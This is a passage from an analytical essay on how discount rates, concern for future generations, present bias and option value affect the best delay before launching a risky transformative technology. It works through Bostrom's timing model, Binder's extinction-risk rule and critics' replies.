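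The best justification I can find comes from a dispute about climate change. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a pure time preference of 0.1%, which he included only to allow for the chance of human extinction. Other economists accused him of imposing his ethics on a public that plainly does discount. One of Greaves's replies is that how people discount their own futures says nothing about how much weight governments should give to future generations. That works for climate change, but much less well for Bostrom's problem, where the years at stake belong to people who are alive and have preferences about them. A planner who wants to respect those preferences therefore has a reason to discount. (Greaves adds that if the preferences are irrational, it isn't clear that a government should respect them.)

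This justification works only if the planner discounts at the rate people actually do. Suppose nobody discounts, Q is 2 and a 50% risk falls by 10% a year. If the planner uses 3% anyway and launches after 6.7 years instead of 9.2, the average person loses about 21 of the 1,811 years she could have expected, measured at her present quality of life, and nobody gains anything. If instead everyone discounts at 3% and the planner does not, the average person loses about half a discounted year.

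Choosing a launch date is harder when people discount at different rates. Suppose half the population doesn't discount and has a best delay of 9.2 years, while the other half discounts at 5% and has a best delay of 5.7 years. Using the average rate of 2.5% gives a compromise of 7.0 years. If the planner instead adds up everyone's own discounted QALYs, the best date is only about three weeks earlier than the patient half's. A successful launch is worth 2,800 years to each of them and 39 discounted years to each of the others, so the impatient half hardly affects the total. Measuring each person's gain relative to what her present life is worth to her makes the best date only about two months earlier than 9.2 years. The 7.0-year compromise may be fair, but the planner needs some principle other than adding up welfare to defend it.

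### What people actually prefer

If a planner's rate should reflect people's preferences, it matters whether they have a steady positive rate at all.

In *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption* (1987), George Loewenstein asked students how much they would pay to get or avoid various things after delays ranging from nothing to ten years. They would pay more for a kiss from a film star of their choice in three days than for one immediately or after any other delay. They would also pay more to avoid a distant electric shock than an imminent one. If they had applied a positive discount rate, they would have paid most when the kiss or shock was immediate. Loewenstein argued that people enjoy looking forward to pleasures, which he called savouring, and dread pains while they wait.

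People waiting for a transition could both savour and dread it, since it might give them a wonderful life or kill them. In the model, savouring and dread change how good each year of waiting is. With a Q of 2 and a 3% discount rate, the best delay would grow from 6.7 to 7.1 years if savouring made those years 10% better, and shrink to 6.3 if dread made them 10% worse. These changes are small. Looking forward to a kiss for a few days is also weak evidence that anyone would savour a launch for years.

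Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (1993), found that preferences also depend on whether people see events as a series. They asked students to choose between a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant and one at a local Greek restaurant, then asked those who preferred the French one when they wanted to go. When offered only the French dinner, 80% wanted it in one month and 20% in two. But when offered both dinners, a month apart, 57% wanted the Greek one first, so many who were impatient for the French dinner on its own wanted to save it for last when it was one of two.

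This is a problem for Bostrom's formula, which adds up discounted years and so assumes that the value of each year doesn't depend on what comes before or after it. That assumption was false for many of the students even with only two dinners. Greaves notes that it is controversial, and that economists often make it because they lack the information to do anything else. The students' preferences don't directly support a later launch, though, because life improves after a successful transition whenever it happens.

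Both experiments were about people's own pleasures and pains. Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney asked about other people's lives in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994). They surveyed about 3,000 American households and had people choose between programmes that would save different numbers of lives at different times. The median respondent considered saving one person today as good as saving six people in 25 years or 45 in a century.

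These answers imply a yearly rate of about 7.2% over the first 25 years and 2.7% over the following 75, so no single rate fits them. A falling rate can also lead people to change their plans. If a planner used 7.2% throughout, the best delay in the 50% example would be 13.5 years with a Q of 1 and 4.9 years with a Q of 2. But the 7.2% rate may mostly reflect reasons other than a discount on welfare itself. For example, someone who expects medicine to improve might think that many of the people in the later programme would survive without it. Parfit wanted people to count reasons of this kind separately.

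The median respondent also considered saving one 20-year-old as good as saving seven 60-year-olds, a stronger preference for the young than their extra years of life could explain. A planner who followed these preferences would give most weight to young people, who lose least by waiting. This favours a later launch, whereas the public's impatience favours an earlier one, so deferring to the public could either lengthen or shorten the delay.

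### The rates that health authorities use

Health authorities must decide whether to discount life-years whenever they compare a treatment that works now with one that works later. The Global Burden of Disease study, which measures how many years of healthy life people lose to each disease, originally discounted those years at 3% but stopped in its 2010 edition. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to pay for, set a standard rate of 3.5% for both costs and health benefits in its 2022 manual.

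The 3.5% rate comes from the Treasury's Green Book, the British government's guide to evaluating policies. The 2003 edition used the Ramsey rule with a ρ of 1.5%, an η of 1 and growth of 2%. Growth therefore accounts for two of the 3.5 percentage points, and they don't belong in a calculation that already counts quality of life. Of the remaining 1.5 points, the Treasury included one to cover the risk of catastrophe, which leaves only half a point for pure time preference, or impatience.

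The table shows the best delays for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Rate | Who uses it | Q = 1 | Q = 2 | Q = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Global Burden of Disease, since 2010 | 9.4 years | 9.2 years | 9.1 years |
| 0.5% | Treasury, for impatience alone | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.9 |
| 1.5% | Bostrom's low rate | 10.4 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| 3% | Bostrom's medium rate | 11.3 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| 3.5% | NICE, standard rate | 11.6 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
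| 5% | Bostrom's high rate | 12.5 | 5.7 | 2.4 |

Greaves lists five well-known sets of discounting assumptions from governments and climate economists. Their rates of pure time preference range from zero to 2%, all below Bostrom's medium rate.

Health authorities also have a reason for discounting besides impatience. Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin (1983) showed that discounting money but not health can lead an agency to postpone a programme forever. Suppose a vaccination programme would cost the same and save the same number of lives whenever it began. Starting a year later makes it 3.5% cheaper in present value without reducing its benefits, so the agency should always put it off for another year. Discounting both at the same rate avoids this. But the main downside of a launch is the chance that it kills people, which the model already measures in years of life, so the discount rate for life-years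 doesn't have to match a separate rate for money.

NICE's manual also allows a discount rate of 1.5% for exceptional treatments. This rate requires that patients would otherwise die or have a very severely impaired life, that the treatment is likely to restore them to full or nearly full health, and that the benefits are likely to last for a very long time. A successful transition as Bostrom describes it would meet all three conditions for people who are already dying. With a Q of 2, discounting at 1.5% shortens the best delay by a year and a half, compared with two and a half years at Bostrom's medium rate.

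## People not yet born and very long futures

All the delays so far were calculated by counting only people alive today. Waiting harms them because, in the model, 2.5% of them die each year. If people born later count just as much, most of that harm is offset, since a launch in fifty years would help the people alive then as much as a launch today would help people now. But a failed launch becomes far worse, because it would also prevent every later generation from existing.

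On a person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. This leaves out almost everyone in the distant future, because any decision large enough to affect the world also affects who meets whom and which children they have. Launching the technology early would lead to different people being born than launching it late, so no particular future person is better or worse off for the choice. On an impersonal view, the welfare of all these possible people still counts.

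### The cost of delay in lives

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how much a delay would cost on the impersonal view. He imagined that an advanced civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, which he took to have about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. Counting a life as about a century, every second of delay then prevents about 30 trillion lives. (Bostrom says "over ten trillion".)

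His other estimate is much larger because it assumes computers could run human minds. A computer powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain needs roughly 10^17. Computers across the supercluster could therefore run 10^38 minds. That comes to about 3 × 10^28 lives for each second of delay, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29.

He says the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge. He concludes that people who want to maximise total welfare should care far more about safety than about speed, even though the numbers seem to make an overwhelming case for speed. On those numbers, no charity could hope to do as much good as someone who brought the settlement of space forward by one second.

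### Why safety outweighs speed

Bostrom argues that a delay uses up only a tiny part of a very long future, whereas a catastrophe destroys all of it. He writes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He defines existential risk as the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential.

He doesn't show the calculation, but it is short. Suppose the good future would last until a fixed date a billion years from now, and every year of it would be equally valuable. If waiting raises the chance of success from 80% to 81%, the longest worthwhile delay, D, satisfies

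0.81 × (1 billion − D) = 0.80 × 1 billion

so D is about 12.3 million years. Bostrom notes that galaxies last for billions of years, so his figure is on the cautious side.

The number of future people doesn't appear in this equation. Whether the supercluster could hold 10^23 people or 10^38, a delay of a million years would lose a thousandth of the possible lives, and a failed launch would lose all of them.

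People would rarely need to wait millions of years, though. Suppose a 50% risk falls by 10% a year and nothing else threatens humanity. With a billion years at stake, the best delay is about 170 years, by which time the risk is about one in 100 million. If the risk falls by only 0.1% a year, the best delay is about 13,000 years. In both cases, waiting another year after that would reduce the risk by less than one in a billion, which is the fraction of the future lost by waiting that year.

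Bostrom used the phrase "astronomical waste" in his paper's title to mean the loss from delay, but other writers often use it to mean the loss from extinction, according to an Effective Altruism Forum entry called *Astronomical waste*.

### From millions of years to months

The argument depends on giving a year of welfare in the distant future the same weight as a year now. Suppose instead that a planner discounts welfare and that the future after a successful launch never ends. The table gives the longest delay she should accept to raise the chance of success from 80% to 81%. The figures exclude welfare during the wait and any other danger.

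| Pure time preference | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|
| 0%, billion-year future | 12.3 million years |
| 0.1% | 12 years |
| 1.5% | 10 months |
| 3% | 5 months |
| 5% | 3 months |

Compared with not discounting, even a 0.1% annual discount rate shortens the delay that one percentage point of safety would justify by a factor of a million. At a 3% rate, postponing the future by one year loses 3% of its value, however long it would last, so one percentage point of safety doesn't justify even a half-year delay.

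Bostrom says that "some degree" of discounting wouldn't change his view that delay forgoes enormous value, but the discount rate would have to be very small. At 3% a year, 10^23 people living a thousand years from now count for about as much as nine billion people today, slightly more than the present population. Settling the supercluster would take far longer than a thousand years, because it is about 100 million light-years across.

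### Binder's rule

Humanity could die out from another cause during the wait, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Binder's 2021 model weighs the yearly risk of this against the risk of launching the technology. The model maximises only the chance that humanity reaches a successful transition, so it gives no weight to welfare before then.

If people launch after t years, they succeed with probability

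e^(−xt) × (1 − P)

where the first part is the chance that humanity is still there and P is the risk of the launch at that time. An existing person with a very large Q faces the same problem, except that x replaces her yearly death rate, m0. The answer therefore has the same form, and people should launch when

P = x/(x + r)

Binder's model has no pure time preference. Adding one puts x + ρ in place of x:

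P* = (x + ρ)/(x + ρ + r)

The yearly death rate drops out because, on the impersonal view, the death of one person before the launch doesn't reduce the number who will benefit, because someone else will be alive instead. Only extinction does. (Many people would reject this, since a birth doesn't make up to anyone for her own death.)

Suppose x is 0.1% and the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The table compares the best delay for humanity with the best delay for existing people who expect a very large Q.

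| Pure time preference | Tolerable risk, everyone counts | Best delay, everyone counts | Best delay, existing people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9% | 38 years | 9.1 years |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 31 | 8.8 |
| 0.5% | 5.4% | 21 | 7.7 |
| 1.5% | 13% | 12.7 | 5.7 |
| 3% | 23% | 7.5 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 33% | 4.1 | 1.7 |

Discounting at 3% a year shortens humanity's best delay by 30 years. It also makes a risk of almost one in four acceptable, while a planner who doesn't discount would accept less than one in a hundred. Nearly the whole case against waiting comes from discounting. Each year of delay reduces the value of a launch by 3.1%, with 3 percentage points due to discounting and 0.1 due to the chance of extinction.

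An analyst can easily count extinction twice here. The 0.1% rate in Stern's climate review was already an allowance for extinction, so using it as ρ and also setting x to 0.1% gives a delay of 31 years instead of the correct 38.

Binder also warned that many actors care more about their own survival than about humanity's. If a government thinks its country has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, it will accept a launch risk of up to 8.7%, well above the 0.9% threshold that is best for humanity. Publishing a safety technique that cut the risk to 5% could then do harm by persuading that government to launch before a more careful one would have launched at a lower risk. A government that cared about all of humanity but discounted the future at 3% would be even more dangerous, because its threshold would be 23%.

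### How large is the other danger?

The value of x matters a great deal to a planner who doesn't discount, and nobody knows it. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) estimated how much extra danger new biotechnology would bring, using forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people debated threats to humanity. About half of them had good records on short-term forecasts, and the rest were subject experts. Clancy calculated that the experts' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the other group's.

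A disagreement of that size matters much more without discounting. If x were 140 times smaller than 0.1%, humanity's best delay would grow from 38 to 85 years with no discounting, but only from 7.5 to 7.7 years with a 3% discount rate.

If x were 1%, ten times larger, the best delay would be 17 years without discounting and 5.7 years at a 3% rate. The danger may also depend on how quickly people get richer. Clancy describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which a larger economy is more dangerous in any given year, but richer people also spend more on safety. Faster growth can then make survival more likely by shortening the dangerous period. If so, people choosing a launch date couldn't treat x as fixed.

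Clancy asked whether to speed up science in general. Faster science improves health and incomes, but it also means terrorists could make new viruses sooner, perhaps before anyone has developed defences. He found that the benefits would outweigh the forecast harms if there were no chance of civilisation ending. Once he included that chance, the answer depended on whose forecasts he used and how much the long-run future is worth. In one version of his model using the experts' forecasts, faster science is a mistake if the future is worth more than 100 years of present social welfare.

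Stated that way, the result translates roughly into a discount rate. An endless future with welfare at its present level is worth 200 years of present welfare at a 0.5% rate, 100 years at 1% and 33 years at 3%. So someone who expects no improvement and discounts at 3% could accept the experts' forecasts and still want faster science, while someone who discounts at 0.5% would not. The translation is rough because a different rate might also change how much the benefits of science are worth. Discounting favours speed here even if life gets no better, because it reduces the value of the future that faster science endangers.

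### When Q includes the number of people

Better wealth and health might not improve existing people's lives enough for discounting to favour haste. A larger population could also make Q high. If all welfare counts equally, Q is the total welfare of everyone alive in a given year after the transition, divided by what that total would be without the transition. Twice as many people with lives as good as ours would give a Q of 2.

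The critical value of Q is also lower than it was for existing people, where it was 1 + (m0 − m1)/r, or 1.23 with 10% yearly progress. When later generations count, the relevant risk is extinction rather than individual death. If success also removes the danger of extinction, the critical value is 1 + x/r, or about 1.01 when x is 0.1%. An improvement of just over 1% in total welfare is then enough for discounting to favour an earlier launch.

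These are the best delays for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year. They now include welfare during the wait.

| Q, counting everyone | No discounting | 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 years | 40 years |
| 2 | 38 | 14 |
| 10 | 38 | 8.4 |
| Very large | 38 | 7.5 |

Without discounting, Q has no effect, because an endless future makes the years before the launch negligible even if life never gets better. With discounting, it matters whether the population would double soon after the launch or only after centuries. At a 3% rate, a doubling that takes 200 years adds almost nothing to the value of success.

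The population might also grow whether or not people launch. Jones allows for this by subtracting the birth rate from the rate of pure time preference. If the population grows by 1% a year, a launch next year will benefit 1% more people than a launch now, so a 3% rate penalises delay only as much as a 2% rate would if the population were constant. With a very large Q, this adjustment raises the best delay from 7.5 to 10.5 years.

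### If the end comes earlier too

The calculation with a billion-year future used a fixed end date. If the stars will burn out at a certain time, each year of delay removes a year from the good future. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that speeding up progress gains much less if it also makes the end come sooner.

Suppose humanity will destroy itself 10,000 years after a successful launch, through a later invention that the launch makes possible. Launching one year earlier then brings the disaster one year earlier. People still get 10,000 good years, but they lose one year of life as it was before the launch. Without discounting, and setting aside the chance of extinction during the wait, a year's delay loses no value and adds a year of ordinary life.

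This strengthens Bostrom's argument for safety, since even the small loss from delay that he weighed against risk may not exist. But it makes no practical difference to someone who discounts at 3%. Events 10,000 years from now have almost no weight for her, so she loses about 3% of the value of a successful launch for each year of delay, whether or not the end date moves.

### Uncertainty about the rate

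A planner who is unsure whether to discount at all could average the possible discount rates, or average the weights those rates give to future benefits. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in the 1990s that the two methods give different results.

Suppose a decision-maker thinks 1% and 3% are equally likely to be the right discount rate. A benefit 200 years away has a weight of 0.135 at 1% and 0.0025 at 3%. The average weight is 0.069, which is what a constant rate of about 1.3% would give. For a benefit a thousand years away, the equivalent constant rate is about 1.07%. The more distant the benefit, the closer this rate gets to 1%, because the weight at 3% contributes very little to the average.

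Weitzman was writing about uncertain returns on money. Applying his method to uncertainty about pure time preference weakens the penalty on delay, even when the delay lasts only a few years, because the planner is postponing a very long future that is worth three times as much at 1% as at 3%. In Binder's example, the best delay is 10.5 years if she uses the average rate of 2%, but about 13 years if she averages the value of each launch date under the two rates.

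The effect is much larger if one of the possible rates is zero. Suppose a successful launch would secure an average of a million more years, and the planner gives a 99% chance that the right rate is 3% and a 1% chance that it is zero. Her best delay is then about 37 years, compared with 7.5 if she were certain of 3%. The zero rate dominates her choice despite its low probability because the million years count in full at that rate but are worth only about 33 years at 3%.

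Someone who is almost sure that impatience is justified may reasonably object to acting as if it weren't. The result depends on adding up values under different moral views as if they were measured in the same unit. If each view instead had influence in proportion to its probability, the 1% chance that impatience is unjustified would hardly change the launch date. Weitzman's argument is more convincing for money, where the uncertainty is about what investments will earn, than for a disagreement about how much later welfare matters.

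### Why leave out future generations?

Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people who already exist and leaves the impersonal view for future work. In the table of Binder's thresholds, counting everyone lengthens the best delay by about 29 years without discounting, but by only about four years at a 3% rate. So the dispute over who counts is mainly among people who discount little, as most philosophers who care about distant generations do.

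The mathematician Olle Häggström was shocked by the restriction because Bostrom's earlier work had done so much to persuade people to care about the distant future. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the paper's statement of its limits a kind of "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom answer critics of a reckless recommendation by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and putting off the other, especially since a catastrophe might come before he writes the second one.

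The restriction departs less from Bostrom's earlier work than Häggström suggests. In 2003, Bostrom argued that people with a person-affecting view should put more emphasis on speed, because existing people must survive long enough to benefit. He thought they had to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone, and his 2026 paper makes the same comparison in detail. But the 2003 paper set out both views together, so readers could see how much depended on the choice between them.

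Häggström also objects that launching immediately at a 95% risk is best in some of the models. In the basic model without discounting, this happens only if safety never improves. Even progress of 0.1% a year is enough to make waiting better. More generally, he objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would be too much, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches. The timing formulas can't answer this objection because they calculate which launch date would be best for people, not who may choose it.

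### What existing people care about

Jan Kulveit objected on LessWrong that even existing people want more than a long and pleasant life. They may want their children to be happy, the world not to end, or to live in a world they understand. Counting their QALYs leaves these wishes out. He also feared that people would quote phrases from the paper to argue for going faster and forget how narrow its assumptions were.

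Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct on its own. He thought it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that it is useful to study the parts separately. He repeated that people's wishes for their children and for their parents pull in opposite directions. He admitted that a wish for the world not to end would need the analysis he had "lamely" set aside. He also thought AI could help people understand the world by giving them better explanations.

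The formula for failures worse than death shows roughly how much Kulveit's point could matter. Suppose the patient would mind the end of humanity, apart from her own death, as much as losing a second life like her present one. With a Q of 2 and a 3% discount rate, the risk at which she should launch falls from 25% to 19%, and her best delay in the 50% example grows from 6.7 to 9 years. If she minds it ten times as much, she should wait 19 years.

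Without discounting, the milder version of this concern adds only about seven weeks of delay, because a concern worth 40 years of present life is small compared with the prospect of 1,400 years that are each twice as good. Wishes about the fate of the world therefore influence people much more if they discount their own future but not those wishes.

Bostrom argued that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones, so "benefit currently existing citizens" describes their behaviour better than equal concern for everyone who might ever live. Another commenter replied that there is a middle position, in which people care less about future generations than about themselves but are still far from indifferent to extinction. Governments do plan for nuclear waste that will stay dangerous for centuries, and most politicians would surely consider it a catastrophe if everyone became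 infertile, even if everyone now alive still had a happy life.

Others in the discussion doubted that this concern is strong. One cited a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, who found that most people don't consider extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. But they also found that more people do when asked to think about the long-term consequences. Most people's values therefore probably lie somewhere between the two columns of delays in Binder's example, and it isn't clear where.

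### A 97% chance of death for all, or certain death for 97%

One reader based an objection on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the simplest model, a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone is therefore as good as one that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% 1,400 more years of life. In both cases, a person can expect 42 more years on average, two more than without a launch.

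Almost everyone would find the second launch appalling. Yet the reader argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because the survivors of the second could have descendants. If the second launch is unacceptable, the first must be too. The reader said the argument applies equally to the later models, which accept lower risks. With a Q of 2 and a 3% discount rate, people should launch at a 25% risk, which corresponds to a certain loss of about two billion lives.

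Bostrom denied that the 97% was ever an acceptable level of risk. He also gave two reasons for treating the cases differently. First, killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance isn't, even if the expected results are identical. Second, a lottery that kills 97% of people leaves the survivors far better off than the dead, which is bad if equality of outcomes matters as well as equality of chances.

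These replies weaken the reader's argument, because they give reasons to condemn the second launch that don't apply to the first. The second launch could have the better outcome and still be the worse thing to do. But the replies don't show that expected years of life settle the question. Someone who accepts Bostrom's replies already thinks that killing and inequality matter in their own right, and the timing formula includes neither. The formula also gives the same value to a disaster that kills two billion people and a one-in-four chance that everyone dies, although only the second could end human history.

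## Learning, present bias and repeated postponement

The best delays calculated so far assume that people choose a launch date once and keep to it, but they could reconsider every year. The LessWrong reader who recoded Bostrom's model wondered whether anyone would ever launch in that case. Suppose the best delay today is three years. A year from now, the people then alive can again expect 40 more years on average, so rerunning the model seems to give three years again. If this repeats every year, the launch never happens.

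This doesn't happen, because the risk has fallen in the meantime. A year of safety work multiplies the risk by e^(−r), while the risk threshold P* stays the same as long as r, Q, the death rates and the discount rate don't change. The best delay is the time the risk takes to fall to P*, so after a year it is one year shorter. For the heart patient, it falls from 2.6 years to 1.6.

### When the same delay keeps coming back

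Calculating the best delay can lead to repeated postponement if safety stops improving and people don't notice. Suppose they expect a 30% risk to fall by 10% a year. With a Q of 1 and a 3% discount rate, their best delay is 6.5 years. If a year of research then achieves nothing but they still expect the risk to fall by 10% a year, their best delay is again 6.5 years. The average person loses about three months of discounted life for each wasted year. If people realized that progress had stopped, they would launch at once, because 30% is below the 44% risk they would accept in a now-or-never choice.

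A delay can also return because of how people count the years they have already had. In Bostrom's version where extra QALYs matter less the more a person has, with a Q of 2 and a 3% discount rate, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by 0.1% a year is 1.9 years. By then the risk is 49.9%, so the wait achieves almost nothing for safety. What it does is give the person two years of life before she gambles, and his formula makes the first years after today extremely valuable. (The formula gives about 1.7 years even if safety never improves. His table shows an immediate launch in that case, perhaps because he compared launching now only with never launching.)

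If she makes a new plan after those 1.9 years and counts her life from zero again, she will want to wait almost as long again. She can avoid this if she keeps counting from the original date or includes her past, since someone who counted 30 earlier years in full would launch immediately.

Finally, the answer can fail because the people who decide change. Bostrom imagines that the people with influence over the launch are always those who gain by waiting because they are neither very old nor very sick. They plan to launch in a few decades, but by then a new group has replaced them and has its own reasons to delay.

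An extreme case shows how postponement could go on forever. Suppose the deciders are always about 20 years old, so their yearly chance of dying is already as low as it would be after a successful launch. If Q is 1, launching this year gains them nothing, and they put it off however small the risk is. They plan to launch when they are older and more likely to die, but by then other 20-year-olds are in charge. A better life after launch would end the postponement, and would end it much sooner if the deciders discount the future, as in the earlier case where people had stopped ageing. The impatience of the young would then help the old and sick, who have no say in the decision.

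### Extra weight on the present

People may also abandon a plan when neither the facts nor the people deciding have changed. The economist Robert Strotz showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) that someone who discounts future outcomes according to how far away they are will generally keep to her plans only if she discounts exponentially. Strotz thought that anyone else could either bind herself to a plan in advance or choose only among plans she would carry out.

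In David Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), a person with present bias discounts the future in the ordinary way, then multiplies the value of everything after the present period by a further factor, β (beta). If β is 0.5, she counts next year's welfare at half its usual value compared with this year's, but she compares two future years with each other in the ordinary way.

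Present bias can lead a person to do unpleasant things late and pleasant things early. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin illustrate this in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) with a student who must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays. The report takes 3 units of effort on the first Saturday, then 5, 8 and 13 on the later ones, and her β is 0.5. On the first Saturday, 3 units today seem worse than half of 5 next week, so she postpones. She does the same on the next two Saturdays, and the report ends up taking 13 units of effort. In a second example, she can see one film over four weeks, and the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 units of enjoyment in that order. A person without present bias waits for the last and best film, but the student goes in the third week because 8 units today seem better than half of 13.

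A launch brings an immediate danger of death and perhaps an immediately better life. Bostrom mentions only the unpleasant side. In a footnote he describes a swimmer who has resolved to swim but hesitates at the edge of cold water. He says exponential discounting could explain the hesitation only with a rate of about 50% per minute. People who controlled a launch might likewise decide "not today" whenever the date arrived.

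Suppose the risk of a launch is always 30%, so waiting doesn't make it safer, and a person decides once a year whether to launch. Her yearly discount factor is 0.97 and her β is 0.5. Her chance of surviving a year is 97.5% before the launch and 1,399 in 1,400 after a successful one.

With a Q of 1, a successful launch gives her this year, worth 1, and later years worth 31.6, which she counts as 15.8. She has a 70% chance of success, so launching is worth 11.75. If she waits, she is sure of this year, worth 1. Launching next year is worth 21.6 after ordinary discounting and the chance of dying first, and she counts this as 10.78, so waiting is worth 11.78. She postpones the launch for a gain of about eleven days, intending to launch next year, but next year she faces the same numbers.

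Never launching is worth only 9.7 by her present standards, so she ends up with the outcome she likes least. Without present bias, she would launch immediately, because launching now would be worth 22.8 and launching next year 22.6.

If Q is 2, launching is worth 23.5 and waiting 22.6, so she launches. No degree of present bias could stop her, because even someone who cared only about this year would prefer a 70% chance of a year twice as good to a certain ordinary one. In the example with a Q of 1, however, the decision is close. She postpones only if β is below 0.56, and at a β of 0.5, a quality improvement of about 4% would be enough to make her launch.

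Endless postponement also depends on her not foreseeing it. O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish people who expect their present bias to go away from people who know it will persist. If she knows hers will persist, she can see that a launch two years from now is worth only 11.67 to her, less than a launch today. She would accept one year's delay but not two, so she launches either this year or next.

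Steady safety progress also brings her postponement to an end. The table gives the launch year when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, for someone who doesn't foresee her bias. (The delays differ slightly from earlier ones because she decides only once a year.)

| | Q = 1 | Q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | after 11 years | after 7 years |
| β of 0.5 | after 13 years | after 5 years |

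The reversal therefore holds for present bias as well as for ordinary discounting. With a Q of 1, she plans to launch after 11 years, puts it off twice, and launches once the risk is 13%. With a Q of 2, she plans to wait seven years, until the risk is 24%, but launches after five, when it is 30%. A deadline would help her only when Q is 1, because when Q is 2 she needs a rule against launching too soon.

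Most worries about pauses concern the lack of a deadline. One danger Bostrom lists is that people might keep extending a pause without ever deciding to make it permanent. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but it could happen if a single dominant developer or an international body had wide discretion over timing. He is therefore more comfortable with a pause by a leading developer acting alone, which ends when a rival catches up. However, the rival would then force the launch regardless of the remaining risk.

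### Waiting in order to learn

People may postpone a launch again because they have learned something since the last decision, rather than because they lack will. Waiting can make the launch safer and can also help people learn how dangerous it would be. If they can't undo a decision and expect to know more later, keeping the choice open has value in itself, which economists call option value.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a government deciding whether to build on a natural area. The government can still build later if it preserves the area now, but it can't restore the area once it has built. If it will learn more about what the area is worth, it has a reason to hold off building, even if it isn't averse to risk. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year, showing that planners who replace uncertain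 outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible action too often.

In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel worked out how long a firm should delay an investment. Lin, Wang and colleagues credit them, along with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, with developing the approach of treating an investment opportunity as an option. A firm that waits gives up the income the project would have earned in the meantime. Suppose the interest rate is 4%, the project's value typically moves up or down by 20% in a year, and the project would pay out 4% of its value each year. The firm should then wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. If the project would pay out 8%, the firm gives up more by waiting and should invest once the project is worth 1.4 times its cost. If it would pay out nothing, the firm gives up no income by waiting and should never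 invest.

Delaying a transition means that some people die before it happens and the rest wait longer for a better life. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the technology would kill everyone and a 70% chance that it is perfectly safe. A test will show which, but it takes time. The table shows how long the test can take before waiting for the result becomes worse for the average person than launching immediately. In the first row, people can never launch a technology that fails the test. In the second, engineers can make it safe within ten more years.

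| | Q = 1, no discounting | Q = 1, 3% | Q = 2, no discounting | Q = 2, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair possible | 6 months | 14 years | 3 months | 3.3 years |
| Repair takes ten years | 12 years | 18 years | 12 years | 7 years |

Surprisingly, the first row shows that someone who doesn't discount wouldn't wait even a year for a perfect test. If the result is bad, the test saves only the 40 years she would have had without the technology, far fewer than the 1,400 a safe launch would bring. At a 3% discount rate and a Q of 1, those 40 years are worth more than half as much as the 1,400, so she will wait 14 years.

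In the second row, a failed test leads to a repair and a later launch, so it saves the long life as well as the short one. The reversal appears again, because discounting lengthens the wait she will accept if life only gets longer, but shortens it if life also becomes twice as good.

### Why a higher interest rate can end the wait for information

*Interest Rates, Irreversibility, and Backward-Bending Investment* (Chetty, 2007) describes a similar conflict in business between learning more and starting sooner. In the model, a firm starts with an estimate of its chance of success and can observe one period's demand before deciding whether to invest. If it does, it revises the estimate and invests only if demand was high enough.

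A firm invests immediately only if the interest rate is within a certain range, and some firms never do. At lower rates, waiting costs so little that the firm prefers to learn first, and at higher rates, rushing is too expensive for a project that might fail. In the earlier drug example, where the chance of success was 90%, the company invests at once if the interest rate is between 6.5% and 153%. If the chance of success is 80%, the range shrinks to between 20% and 100%, and if it is below 75%, the company always waits for the research. Chetty shows that more confident firms generally have wider ranges, which produces his backward-bending curve.

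He expects a rise in interest rates to increase investment mainly where firms have the most to learn, as in young high-technology businesses, and more in the short run than the long run. But a higher rate always lowers the value of the firm, even when it makes the firm act sooner. Likewise, when discounting brings the best launch date forward, it lowers the value of launching but lowers the value of waiting more.

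### Spreading a technology while watching for harm

A single launch gives people no chance to try the technology in one place first. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, instead let sectors adopt the technology at different times. The new technology grows faster than the old one, but it may turn out to be harmful. If a disaster reveals the harm, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. In the main version of their model, the damage in each sector is at least as large as the technology's output there, and this damage grows as the technology improves.

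Society learns about the risk simply by waiting. In one numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so, it arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best plan is therefore to adopt the technology first in the sectors where the damage would be smallest and add others as confidence grows, slowly at first and then faster.

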